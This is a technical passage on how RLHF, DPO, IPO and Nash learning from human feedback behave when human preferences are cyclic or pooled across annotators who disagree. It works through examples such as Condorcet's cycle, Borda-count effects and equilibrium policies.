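Any response can win. The last row is the most misleading because the fitted reward matches the data perfectly, yet it puts A furthest ahead of the one response that beats A.

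A low temperature $\beta$ magnifies A's lead of 0.134. With a uniform reference policy and half the data comparing A with B, the policy produces A 75% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$, even though judges would choose C over A two-thirds of the time.

Lowering the temperature $\beta$ as data accumulate let DPO's error vanish when a true reward existed, but it makes things worse here. Suppose the developer picks the pair for each comparison uniformly at random. The true best fit then gives every response the same reward, and the standard error of a fitted reward difference is about $2.8/\sqrt n$. The log-odds between two responses in the trained policy differ from the reference by the fitted reward difference divided by $\beta$, so under the schedule $\beta = c/\sqrt n$ their standard deviation is $2.8/c$ at every sample size. At $c = 1$, a shift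 of one standard deviation changes the odds by a factor of 17 relative to the reference. The policy therefore strongly favours some response, but which one depends on chance, however much data there is. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the policy does settle on one response, but that response is determined by the mix of pairs.

### What counts as an error without a true reward

The suboptimality gap is undefined without a true reward, so calling RLHF and DPO "biased" on cyclic data requires another standard of comparison, and the choice of standard matters.

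One candidate is fit to the preferences, measured by excess loss. This is well defined for any data, but its value depends on the mix of pairs. The rewards fitted to the A-heavy data have an excess loss of 0.051 on that mix and 0.061 on the even mix, where equal rewards have a lower loss. Fit is also a measure of the implicit reward, not of the policy's responses.

Another is the win rate, the probability that a judge prefers a response from this policy to one from a rival policy. Always answering A wins half the time against a policy that chooses uniformly, as does always answering B or C. Always answering A wins only a third of the time against a policy that always answers C, while choosing uniformly wins half the time against any policy. The uniform policy therefore has the best worst-case win rate. With the even mix, RLHF and DPO reach it only if the reference policy was already uniform.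 If the reference gives A 80% and the others 10% each, both methods keep those probabilities, and a policy that always answers C beats the result 62% of the time.

The third candidate, average welfare, can't be calculated from the pooled preferences alone. It is defined only if each person has a reward, even though the group doesn't. If Condorcet's annotators each value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, every response has an average of 1. If the annotator who ranks A, B, C instead values them at 20, 10 and 0, the averages are 7, 4 and 1. Annotators who always follow their rankings make the same choices in both cases, so the data are identical.

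*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues for averaging the groups' rewards because comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a constant. Changing one group's constant can change which response is best for the worst-off group. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same ranking whatever the constants are. This argument doesn't address the scale of the rewards, which the Bradley–Terry model sets. If two groups have the same priorities but one labels more carefully, that group gets larger reward differences and so counts for more in the average.

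### Separating the reward from the cycle

The way Jiang and colleagues split log-odds into a reward part and a cyclic part gives the first of these yardsticks some structure. The reward part consists of the differences between the scores $r$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\big(\ell_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\big)^2,$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the pair's share of the data. If every pair has the same weight, a response's score is just its average log-odds against all responses, counting zero against itself. In Condorcet's example A's score is $(0 + 0.69 - 0.69)/3 = 0$, and so are the others.

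| Comparison | Log-odds | Reward part, even mix | Cyclic part, even mix | Reward part, half A–B | Cyclic part, half A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| B over C | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.14 | 0.83 |
| C over A | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.14 | 0.83 |

When half the data compares A with B, 10% of the weighted squared log-odds counts as reward. That reward comes entirely from the weighting, not from any judge, and it is close to what RLHF and DPO fit.

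Xing estimates that the cyclic part adds an excess loss of roughly one eighth of its square. This is because, near even odds, a small change in log-odds changes a probability by a quarter as much, and the KL divergence between two such probabilities is about twice the square of their difference. The estimate is 0.060 for the even mix, where the exact value is 0.057, and 0.054 for the A-heavy mix, where the exact value is 0.051.

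Jiang and colleagues also split the cyclic part into cycles around triangles, which are sets of three responses all compared with one another, and a harmonic part, which runs around longer loops that those triangles don't fill in. Developers can use this distinction to decide where to look, because judges can recheck a suspicious triangle, but a harmonic cycle can't be traced to a small set of responses.

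Xing applies the decomposition to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models. After he drops ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remain. The cyclic part is 4.2% of the total. Sampling noise alone would give 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% one time in twenty. Giving each model its best single score loses 0.0024 nats per vote, partly because of noise, compared with 0.057 in Condorcet's example. If ties count as half a win for each side, the cyclic part is only borderline significant. These votes pool many prompts and visitors, so they provide little evidence about cycles among answers to one prompt, but they suggest that a scalar score can be formally wrong with almost no loss.

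### Pooling annotators who each have a reward

Preferences can fail to fit any single reward function even when they contain no cycles. This can happen when we pool the preferences of two equally large groups, each of which follows Bradley–Terry. In the first group, the reward for A is 4 higher than for B, and B and C have equal rewards. In the second, A and B have equal rewards, and the reward for B is 4 higher than for C. In both groups, the reward for A is therefore 4 higher than for C.

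| Comparison | First group | Second group | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| B over C | 50% | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |
| A over C | 98% | 98% | 98% | 4.0 |

The pooled preferences rank A above B and B above C, with no cycle. But a reward that matched the A–B and B–C preferences would put A 2.1 above C, while the A–C preferences imply a gap of 4.0. Half the annotators are indifferent between A and B, so the pooled share preferring A to B can't exceed 75%, however strongly the other half prefers A.

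With equal numbers of each pair, RLHF and DPO both fit rewards with steps of 1.32, which give probabilities of 79% for neighbours and 93% for A over C. The excess loss is 0.013. The one-eighth rule overestimates it at 0.05 because these log-odds are too large for the rule to be accurate. The average rewards of the two groups have steps of 2, so the fitted reward is the average reward shrunk by a third. Training on it has the same effect as training on the average reward at 1.5 times the temperature. This failure is mild because the two groups happen to mirror each other.

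A perfect fit to pooled preferences can be worse than an imperfect one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes three equally common types of reader who judge short, medium and long summaries. One type values them at 0, 1 and 4, another at 4, 1 and 0, and the last at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But a randomly chosen reader prefers the medium summary to each of the others 50.3% of the time, and short and long tie. A Bradley–Terry reward reproduces these figures exactly, with the medium summary 0.013 ahead. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with a uniform reference policy, DPO then produces the medium summary 36% of the time, while the best policy for the average reward would produce it 2% of the time. The pooled data pass the cycle-sum test and the excess loss is zero, so the problem cannot be detected from those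 data.

### Why the fit follows the Borda count

A short calculation explains what both methods are doing in these examples. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{y'} w_{yy'}\,P(y \succ y') = \sum_{y'} w_{yy'}\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big).$$

The fitted reward matches each response's overall win rate, even when it gets every individual pair wrong. If all responses face the same mix of opponents, a response with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. That win rate is a rescaled version of the Borda count from voting theory.

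*Distributional Preference Learning* proves this for reward models with no restriction on their form and pairs chosen uniformly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to DPO and to any fixed distribution from which the two responses are drawn independently. The A-heavy mix is one such distribution, with A, B and C sampled 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. Their Borda counts are 0.53 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.47 for B, which matches the fitted order. A ranks first because it is compared more often with B, which it beats, than with C. In DPO, the count orders the ratios $\pi/\mu$, so a response with a high count can still be rare if the reference policy seldom produces it.

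The same result shows when pooling is safe. According to *Distributional Preference Learning*, if each person's departures from the average utility of a response are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then under a weak further condition the fitted order matches the order of average utility. The two orders tend to differ when a few responses divide people and the rest don't. If people always choose what they prefer, the Borda count averages a response's percentile in each person's own ranking, and that percentile can't exceed 100 however much the response matters to the person.

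RLHF and DPO may also fail to favour the response that a majority prefers. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses and five annotators. Two annotators rank the responses 1, 2, 3, and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. So 60% of annotators prefer response 3 to each of the others. But all five prefer response 1 to response 2, which gives response 1 a higher Borda count than response 3. Fitting Bradley–Terry to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives response 1 a reward 0.31 higher than that of response 3. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with a uniform reference policy, the model therefore produces response 1 about 95% of the time.

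The majority could make response 3 win by lying. If its three members claimed to rank the responses 3, 2, 1, response 1 would lose to response 2 as well, and response 3 would rank first. *Distributional Preference Learning* identifies this incentive to lie as a known weakness of the Borda count that preference learning inherits. People who rate a public chatbot on a contested topic might lie in this way, though it is less clear that paid annotators would bother.

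The dependence on sampled opponents also appears with realistic preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* estimates rewards for political groups from Pew Research Center surveys and tests whether sampling the answer options differently could change the Borda order. It could for 306 of 1,519 questions, including 136 where the top option changed. In half of the affected cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The survey participants never compared options in pairs, and an answer about one's own plans is not quite a preference over chatbot replies, so these figures illustrate the sensitivity but don't measure it for real training data.

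*Distributional Preference Learning* gives an example closer to practice. It uses a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion was used. The paper then measures how often each reward model scores a harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one.

| Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
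|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both pooled, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses a model that estimates a range of utilities for each reply and uses the bottom of that range as the reply's score. A reply that is very good by one standard and very bad by the other gets a low score. This recovers some of what pooling lost, even though no one recorded which standard applied to which label.

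### When the reward class is also too small

The Borda result assumes an unrestricted reward. With equal numbers of each pair, the fitted reward then scores one response above another whenever every annotator prefers it. Voting theory calls this property Pareto optimality. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over linear rewards can violate it. Doing so can also violate pairwise majority consistency, another axiom from voting theory, which requires the learned ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some reward in the class can do so. Both violations can also occur with a broad family of other convex losses.

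A small example based on the same idea as their proof shows how unanimity can fail. The features are formality and accuracy, and the data contain three responses.

| Response | Formality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

All annotators value accuracy. 60% of them also like formality and rank the responses A, B, C, while the other 40% dislike it strongly enough to rank them C, B, A. The annotators therefore split 60 to 40 on every pair, and the best-fitting reward spaces the three responses evenly. Formality alone would put B much closer to A than to C, so spacing them evenly requires a negative weight on accuracy. The fitted weights are 0.54 for formality and −0.54 for accuracy. Between two new responses of equal formality, this reward always scores the less accurate one higher, although every annotator would prefer the more accurate one.

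The axiom is violated only if the data include a pair that all annotators rank the same way, and including such a pair raises the weight on accuracy. Adding a fourth response that matches C except for 0.01 less accuracy still produces a violation. The weight on accuracy rises only to −0.18, so the reward ranks the fourth response above C even though every annotator prefers C. DPO with a log-linear policy on the same features learns the same implicit reward. Pooled disagreement and a limited reward class can together produce an error that neither would produce alone. If all annotators shared one linear reward and chose by Bradley–Terry, the fit would recover that reward. Even with annotators who disagree, a lookup table would respect unanimity among the responses in the data.

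Ge and colleagues respond with a voting rule for linear rewards that satisfies both axioms. They also prove that every linear rule that considers only which side wins each majority violates Pareto optimality in some case. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm, which learns a linear reward with fewer axiom violations than the usual Bradley–Terry fit on both synthetic and real data. Both approaches choose more carefully among rankings that all contradict someone's preferences, but neither removes a cycle.

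### What labels from known annotators would repair

Even when each person has their own reward and the trouble comes only from pooling, anonymous labels can't recover the average reward, however many there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* has an example in which 90% of people prefer one response by 0.5, and 10% find it offensive and put it 10.5 below the alternative. The alternative has the higher average reward, but the offensive response wins 56% of the pooled comparisons. It would win just as often in a population where everyone preferred it by 0.24. A method that sees only the pooled choices has to treat these two populations alike. Starting from a uniform reference policy, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the offensive response a probability of 92% in both. The paper proves that this ambiguity arises for any continuous rule that turns rewards into choices. *Distributional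 Preference Learning* has a similar theorem for people who always choose what they prefer.

Knowing that the same person supplied two labels already helps. Such pairs of labels reveal how much reward differences vary between people, because a population that splits into firm camps repeats its choices more often than one that is mildly undecided. To a second-order approximation, the pooled probability is

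$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u),$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the reward difference for person $u$ and $\bar\Delta$ is its average. Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. In the example with two groups, the differences between A and B are 4 and 0, so the variance is 4. Solving for $\bar\Delta$ with this variance gives 2.1, close to the true average of 2, where the uncorrected value was 1.05. The same goes for B and C, and the groups agree on A and C, so that value stays at 4.0. The cycle sum falls from −1.9 in the raw log-odds to 0.2. A reward that didn't exist in the pooled data has nearly reappeared.

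If every type of annotator labels every pair, keeping only the pairs on which all types agree removes the error exactly. In the example, both groups choose A over B with probability $0.982 \times 0.5 = 0.491$, and both choose B with probability $0.018 \times 0.5 = 0.009$. The log of the ratio is 4, and dividing by the number of types gives 2, the true average. This works in general because Bradley–Terry odds multiply across independent choices, so the log-odds of a unanimous choice are the sum of all the types' reward differences. The DPO loss then uses only the unanimous pairs and multiplies the difference in implicit reward by the number of types.

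This method discards comparisons on which the types disagree, which in this example are half of the A–B comparisons. With ten types who are each evenly split, it would keep only one comparison in 512. The paper proves that with more than three types, no loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference policy can use the disagreements and still recover the best policy from unlimited data.

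Training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and relabelling the data avoids the waste. But DPO was meant to make reward models unnecessary, and this method needs one for each type. Explicit rewards therefore have an advantage separate from those that come from model capacity, because scores from several models can be averaged before training a policy, whereas a single DPO loss must average and fit at the same time.

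The paper tests the unanimity method on Llama 3 8B, with three simulated types of annotator who prefer long, short and medium-length text. The method raises agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But the simulation resamples the three labels for every pair until they agree, so it doesn't measure the method's main drawback, which is losing the pairs on which labels disagree. DPO also trails the reward model by 22 points, about five times what it gains from fixing the labels, so pooling the three types' labels was the smaller source of DPO's error in this experiment.

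All of these repairs assume that each annotator, or each type of annotator, has their own reward. They don't help when a single judge's several criteria produce cyclic preferences, because a separate reward model for that judge would still have to fit the same cycle.

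## Methods that do not assume a reward

When preferences are cyclic, a method can instead train a policy for a high win rate against a rival policy. This win rate is defined for any preferences, so the method does not need to assume Bradley–Terry or even transitivity. The choice of rival affects what the policy learns.

### Identity preference optimization

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, keep the rival fixed. In the simplest version of their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), the rival is the reference policy $\mu$. For a given prompt, the win rate of a response and the objective are

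$$w(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big], \qquad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[w(y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

The penalty weight $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in RLHF. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this as the RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward, so the solution has the same form as before:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{w(y)/\tau}.$$

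A preference cycle does no harm here, because every response in the cycle still has a win rate against $\mu$.

IPO reaches this policy without estimating $w$. It minimises the average over the comparisons of

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\mu(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\mu(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

To see why this works, write $u(y) = \log(\pi(y)/\mu(y))$ and suppose judges prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$. The response $y$ is then the winner in a fraction $p$ of the records and the loser in the rest, and the expected loss on this pair is

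$$\left(u(y) - u(y') - \frac{p - \frac12}{\tau}\right)^2 + \text{a constant}.$$

Each pair therefore has its own ideal gap, $(p-\frac12)/\tau$. Around a cycle these gaps can't all hold, so least squares finds a compromise. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$, setting the derivative with respect to $u(y)$ to zero gives

$$u(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[u(y')\big] = \frac{w(y) - \frac12}{\tau}.$$

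So $u(y)$ equals $w(y)/\tau$ plus a constant, which gives the policy $\pi^*$. On cyclic data the minimum loss is above zero, but $\pi^*$ still attains it. Azar and colleagues prove that this minimiser is unique if the comparisons cover every response that the reference policy can produce.

### Where the improvement comes from

With an unrestricted policy and a fixed $\tau$, IPO, a direct method, approaches $\pi^*$ as comparisons accumulate, even though no reward exists. Azar and colleagues point out that estimating the win rates and running ordinary RLHF with them as rewards would converge to the same policy. The improvement therefore comes from choosing a target that always exists, not from skipping the reward model.

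Skipping the reward model can even hurt when the policy is restricted. Suppose the formal, casual and mixed replies have true rewards 1, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and the policy's only feature is formality. IPO's squared loss pulls equally towards formal and casual replies, so the policy stays at the reference for every $\tau$. If a separate second stage maximises the same win rates at $\tau = 0.05$, the policy produces one of the two good replies about 99% of the time. Shi and colleagues found this advantage for RLHF over DPO.

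Despite their different assumptions, IPO and DPO both order the ratios $\pi/\mu$ by win rate when policies are unrestricted and pairs are drawn independently, because DPO follows the Borda count. They differ in how far they move the policy from $\mu$. If 80% of judges prefer one response to another and the dataset compares them three times, the preferred response wins all three comparisons 51% of the time. DPO then keeps pushing the loser's probability towards zero, whatever $\beta$ is. IPO stops when the log of the winner's $\pi/\mu$ divided by the loser's reaches $1/(2\tau)$. If the two responses are equally likely under $\mu$, the winner gets 62% of their combined probability at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$.

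Azar and colleagues also report an experiment in which IPO and DPO favour different responses. Of four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth. IPO favours the fourth response and DPO the first. With equal numbers of each pair and full convergence, DPO would also rank the fourth highest, because the fourth wins 75% of its comparisons and the first only 50%. The result therefore probably reflects which comparisons they sampled or how they trained.

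### The choice of rival

The rival can be a policy other than the reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution for any fixed rival, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the fact that this solution depends explicitly on how the compared responses are sampled. In practice, the rival is whatever produced the responses in the dataset.

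This matters most when preferences are cyclic. In Condorcet's example, with A, B and C equally likely under the reference policy, every response has a win rate of one half, so IPO leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose the reference policy can also write a close paraphrase of A, and all four texts are equally likely. C beats both versions of A, so its win rate rises to 0.54, while B's falls to 0.46. At $\tau = 0.01$, the policy trained with IPO answers C 97% of the time. Language models can express almost any answer in many ways, so this sensitivity to paraphrases is a practical weakness.

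A policy trained against one rival may also lose badly to another. If IPO learns to answer C because the reference policy mostly answers A, a policy that always answers B will beat it two-thirds of the time.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look instead for a policy that holds its own against every rival. They describe a game in which two players each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is the win rate $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ and the second player's is $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The target is

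$$\pi^{\mathrm{N}} = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many responses. Let $v$ be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. The win rate is linear in each policy, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the second player can hold the first to at most $v$, and therefore guarantee a win rate of $1-v$. Both players have the same choices, so they can guarantee the same win rate, which means $v = 1 - v$ and $v = \frac12$. If both players choose a policy that guarantees one half, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

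For Condorcet's example, suppose a policy gives A, B and C probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. A rival that always answers A wins with probability $\frac12 + (b-c)/6$, which is at most one half only if $b \le c$. The same argument for rivals that always answer B or C gives $c \le a$ and $a \le b$, so each response must have probability one third. If the paraphrase of A is added, the two versions of A share its third, and B and C keep theirs.

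The equilibrium can favour a response with a lower average win rate than another. Suppose judges now prefer A to B 90% of the time, while B still beats C and C still beats A two-thirds of the time. A has the highest average win rate, so IPO with a uniform reference policy favours A. The equilibrium gives A and B 23% each and C 55%. C is common because it beats A, and without enough of C, a rival policy could win more than half the time by choosing A, which usually beats B.

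Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty for each player and prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it with the quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always. At this equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself, so IPO's formula applies with the policy as its own rival:

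$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{P(y \,\succ\, \pi)/\tau}.$$

The table compares the two methods in Condorcet's example when the reference policy favours A. IPO's rival here is the reference policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate against its toughest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 10% | 10% | 38% |
| IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 69% | 3% | 28% | 39% |
| Nash learning, $\tau = 0.1$ | 63% | 7% | 30% | 41% |
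| IPO, $\tau = 0.01$ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Nash learning, $\tau = 0.01$ | 34% | 29% | 37% | 49% |

IPO and Nash learning perform similarly when the penalty is strong. Lowering the penalty makes IPO easier to beat and Nash learning harder to beat.

Even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the equilibrium can also miss the highest average reward if the policy class is restricted. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are $0$, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. The policy must produce the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing those two gives the highest average reward, 0.73. The third response has a reward of only 0.69, but it beats that mixture 50.5% of the time, so the equilibrium always chooses it.

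### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

An equilibrium is harder to find than the best reply to a fixed rival, because the rival changes as the policy learns. In self-play preference optimization, from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), one policy can play both sides because both players have the same choices, so no separate opponent has to be trained. In the practical version that *REBEL* (2024) describes, each round has four steps.

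1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Have a judge, or a model trained on judges' choices, compare the responses in pairs.
3. Use each response's win rate against the others as its reward.
4. Update the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm, and start again with new samples.

Suppose the policy in Condorcet's example writes A twice, B once and C once. If a comparison between the two copies of A counts as a tie, the win rates are 0.50 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.56 for C. The update makes C more common because A was too common. Once C is too common, the next updates make B more common. A fixed reward could not produce these shifts, because the score of a response here depends on what else the policy currently writes.

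Such updates can circle the equilibrium without settling on it. According to Munos and colleagues, many of these methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, and storing many large language models to average over them takes a lot of memory. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy, and they prove that the latest policy converges. After $T$ updates, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates at $\tau = 0.1$ and 8 million at $\tau = 0.01$. Actual convergence may be faster, but the proof assumes that the policy is a table of probabilities and that the win rates are known exactly.

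IPO can also use a changing rival by collecting new comparisons between responses from the current policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes this online version as equivalent to Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues make the narrower claim that it approximates the equilibrium through self-play, a special case of Nash-MD.

The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The table shows how often each trained model's summary won.

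| Method | Against the starting model | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, best version | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Best reply to the starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The best reply has the same objective as IPO with the reference policy as its rival. Its poor result against RLHF suggests that a fixed, weak rival is a bad choice, since comparisons with a rival that nearly always loses do little to distinguish good summaries from better ones. But the best reply also beat the starting model less often than the other models did, even though it was trained to beat that model, so the preference model, the KL penalty or the optimisation must explain part of the result.

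Nash-MD's 59.8% comes from the best of several settings of the blend, and RLHF used a separate reward model whose quality may have differed. Munos and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment to show that one method is superior. The experiment also doesn't measure how many cycles the judges' preferences contained, so the gain may be unrelated to handling cycles.

### When the equilibrium mixes responses

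Assuming no ties, Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps several responses as the penalty goes to zero if and only if no response beats every other response by a majority. A response that beats every other in this way is called a Condorcet winner. If there is one, always choosing it wins more than half the time against any other policy, so it is the only equilibrium. Conversely, if the equilibrium is a single response, no other response can beat it, so it is the Condorcet winner. The equilibrium also cannot mix exactly two responses, because one would beat the other and therefore beat the mixture.

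Nash learning can thus find a majority choice that RLHF misses. In the example with five annotators, RLHF and DPO favoured response 1, but the equilibrium policy always gives response 3, which a majority prefers to each alternative.

Liu and colleagues also show that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. For $m \ge 3$ annotators and $n$ responses, the probability falls like

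$$n^{1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

up to logarithmic factors, which is $1/\sqrt n$ for three annotators and $1/n$ for any even number of them. The result holds for the Luce model with bounded weights, and they conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without a KL penalty. But as with their result on cycles, the mixing depends on the same small panel judging everything. If each label comes from a new annotator, Nash learning collapses to the response with the largest weight, just as RLHF does.

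Munos and colleagues also present mixing as a way to respect different groups. In their example, one group prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the responses in its other pairs. RLHF without a KL penalty always chooses response 1 if the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and response 2 if it is slightly larger. In both cases, the equilibrium policy chooses each response about one third of the time. This contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With group shares of 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8%, the fitted rewards differ by only about 0.01 between responses adjacent in rank, so at $\beta = 0.1$ and with a uniform reference policy, RLHF produces responses 1, 2 and 3 about 37%, 30% and 33% of the time.

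Mixing also doesn't guarantee a minority any share of the responses. If 51% of people prefer A to every alternative, the equilibrium policy always outputs A. When the policy mixes responses, their proportions depend on which responses beat which and need not match the sizes of the groups.

Random answers may be undesirable in themselves. It's fine for a model to write a different poem for each user, but two people who ask about the same legal deadline should get the same advice. A developer could require a single answer, but would then lose the guarantee. Even with the mixture, the disagreement in Condorcet's example remains, since two-thirds of judges would still prefer some other response to whichever one a user receives.

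### How much average welfare can Nash learning lose?

A policy that wins comparisons can still leave people worse off on average. Liu and colleagues cite Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) among those who use social choice theory to study how well alignment methods combine different people's preferences. A short calculation shows how much average welfare Nash learning can lose.

Suppose each person values every response between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(b(U(y) - U(y')))$, where $U$ is that person's value and $b$ measures how sharply people choose. Let $y^*$ be the response with the highest average value. An equilibrium policy without a penalty wins at least half the time against $y^*$. In those comparisons, a person who gains $D$ from the policy's response adds at most $bD/4$ to its win rate above one half, since the logistic curve is never steeper than $1/4$.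 A person who loses $D$ subtracts at least $(\sigma(b) - \frac12)D$, because the curve flattens as differences grow. The policy's average loss relative to $y^*$ can therefore be at most

$$\kappa = \frac{b/4}{\sigma(b) - \frac12}$$

times its average gain. The average gain can't exceed the policy's own average value, so the average value of $y^*$ is at most $\kappa$ times that of the policy. The factor $\kappa$ is 1.08 at $b = 1$, 2.5 at $b = 5$ and 5 at $b = 10$, and grows like $b/2$ after that.

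The loss can come close to this limit. At $b = 10$, let 10% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 90% value A at 0 and B at 0.023. B wins 50.2% of comparisons, so Nash learning always chooses B when there is no penalty. B's average value is 0.021, compared with 0.1 for A. RLHF, DPO and IPO also choose B at a low enough temperature, because B wins the only available comparison.

RLHF can do worse than Nash learning's limit when its data compare the wrong pairs of answers. With $b = 10$ as before, suppose the developer compares the model's answers mainly with expert answers that the model can't write. Everyone values the expert answer at 1 and A at 0.5, while 2% of people value B at 1 and the rest value it at 0. A beats the expert answer 0.7% of the time and B beats it 1.0% of the time, so the fitted reward is higher for B. At $\beta = 0.1$, and with A and B equally likely at the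 start, RLHF answers B 98% of the time and average value falls to 0.03, whereas always answering A would give 0.5. In a direct comparison A beats B 97% of the time, so Nash learning chooses A if its preference model predicts this correctly. RLHF also ranks A higher once direct comparisons make up more than about 0.2% of the data.

### Preference models with more than one number

Nash learning needs a preference model that predicts the result of any comparison. One option is a network that reads both responses together. It can represent cycles, but its prediction may change when the responses swap places, and comparing all pairs of 64 responses takes 2,016 evaluations. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems with a general preference model, which reads each response once and gives it a vector. With two numbers per response, the log-odds that A beats B are

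$$s(A,B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

This product is antisymmetric, so swapping A and B changes only its sign. It equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. Three vectors of length 0.89, each 120 degrees from the next, give log-odds of 0.69 for each response over the next, which reproduces Condorcet's example. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_1 - b_1$, which is Bradley–Terry. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of $2k$ numbers can represent any preferences among $k$ responses.

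A model with fixed vectors can still be too limited. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats all three responses in the cycle. With two numbers per response, the vectors for A, B and C would all have to lie in the half-plane on one side of D, but vectors in a half-plane can't form a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that representing such a D requires more than two numbers, and that for any fixed vector length some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary reward to the product:

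$$s(y,y') = r(y) - r(y') + v_y^\top W v_{y'},$$

where $W$ is an antisymmetric matrix. D then simply gets a higher reward $r$.

Preference models can be misspecified just as reward models can, and even unlimited data does not remove the resulting error. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues' theory assumes a known preference model, while a later analysis by Ye and colleagues assumes that the model belongs to a finite class. Neither assumption covers a network that cannot represent the true preferences.

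A more flexible model also doesn't make up for missing comparisons. If the data contain only the A–B and B–C pairs from Condorcet's cycle, the model can wrongly predict that A beats C, just as a fitted reward does. Nash learning would then always answer A.

The reported benchmark gains are weak evidence of how well these models handle cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues report that their model predicts cyclic preferences almost perfectly and consistently beats Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2. But RewardBench has only one preferred and one rejected response per prompt, so a sufficiently flexible scalar reward could score 100%. The gain on RewardBench must therefore come from easier training or better generalisation. Huang and colleagues report a gain of 1.23% on RewardBench 2 with Gemma-2B-it, a small model, and credit much of their model's advantage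 to its handling of ties.

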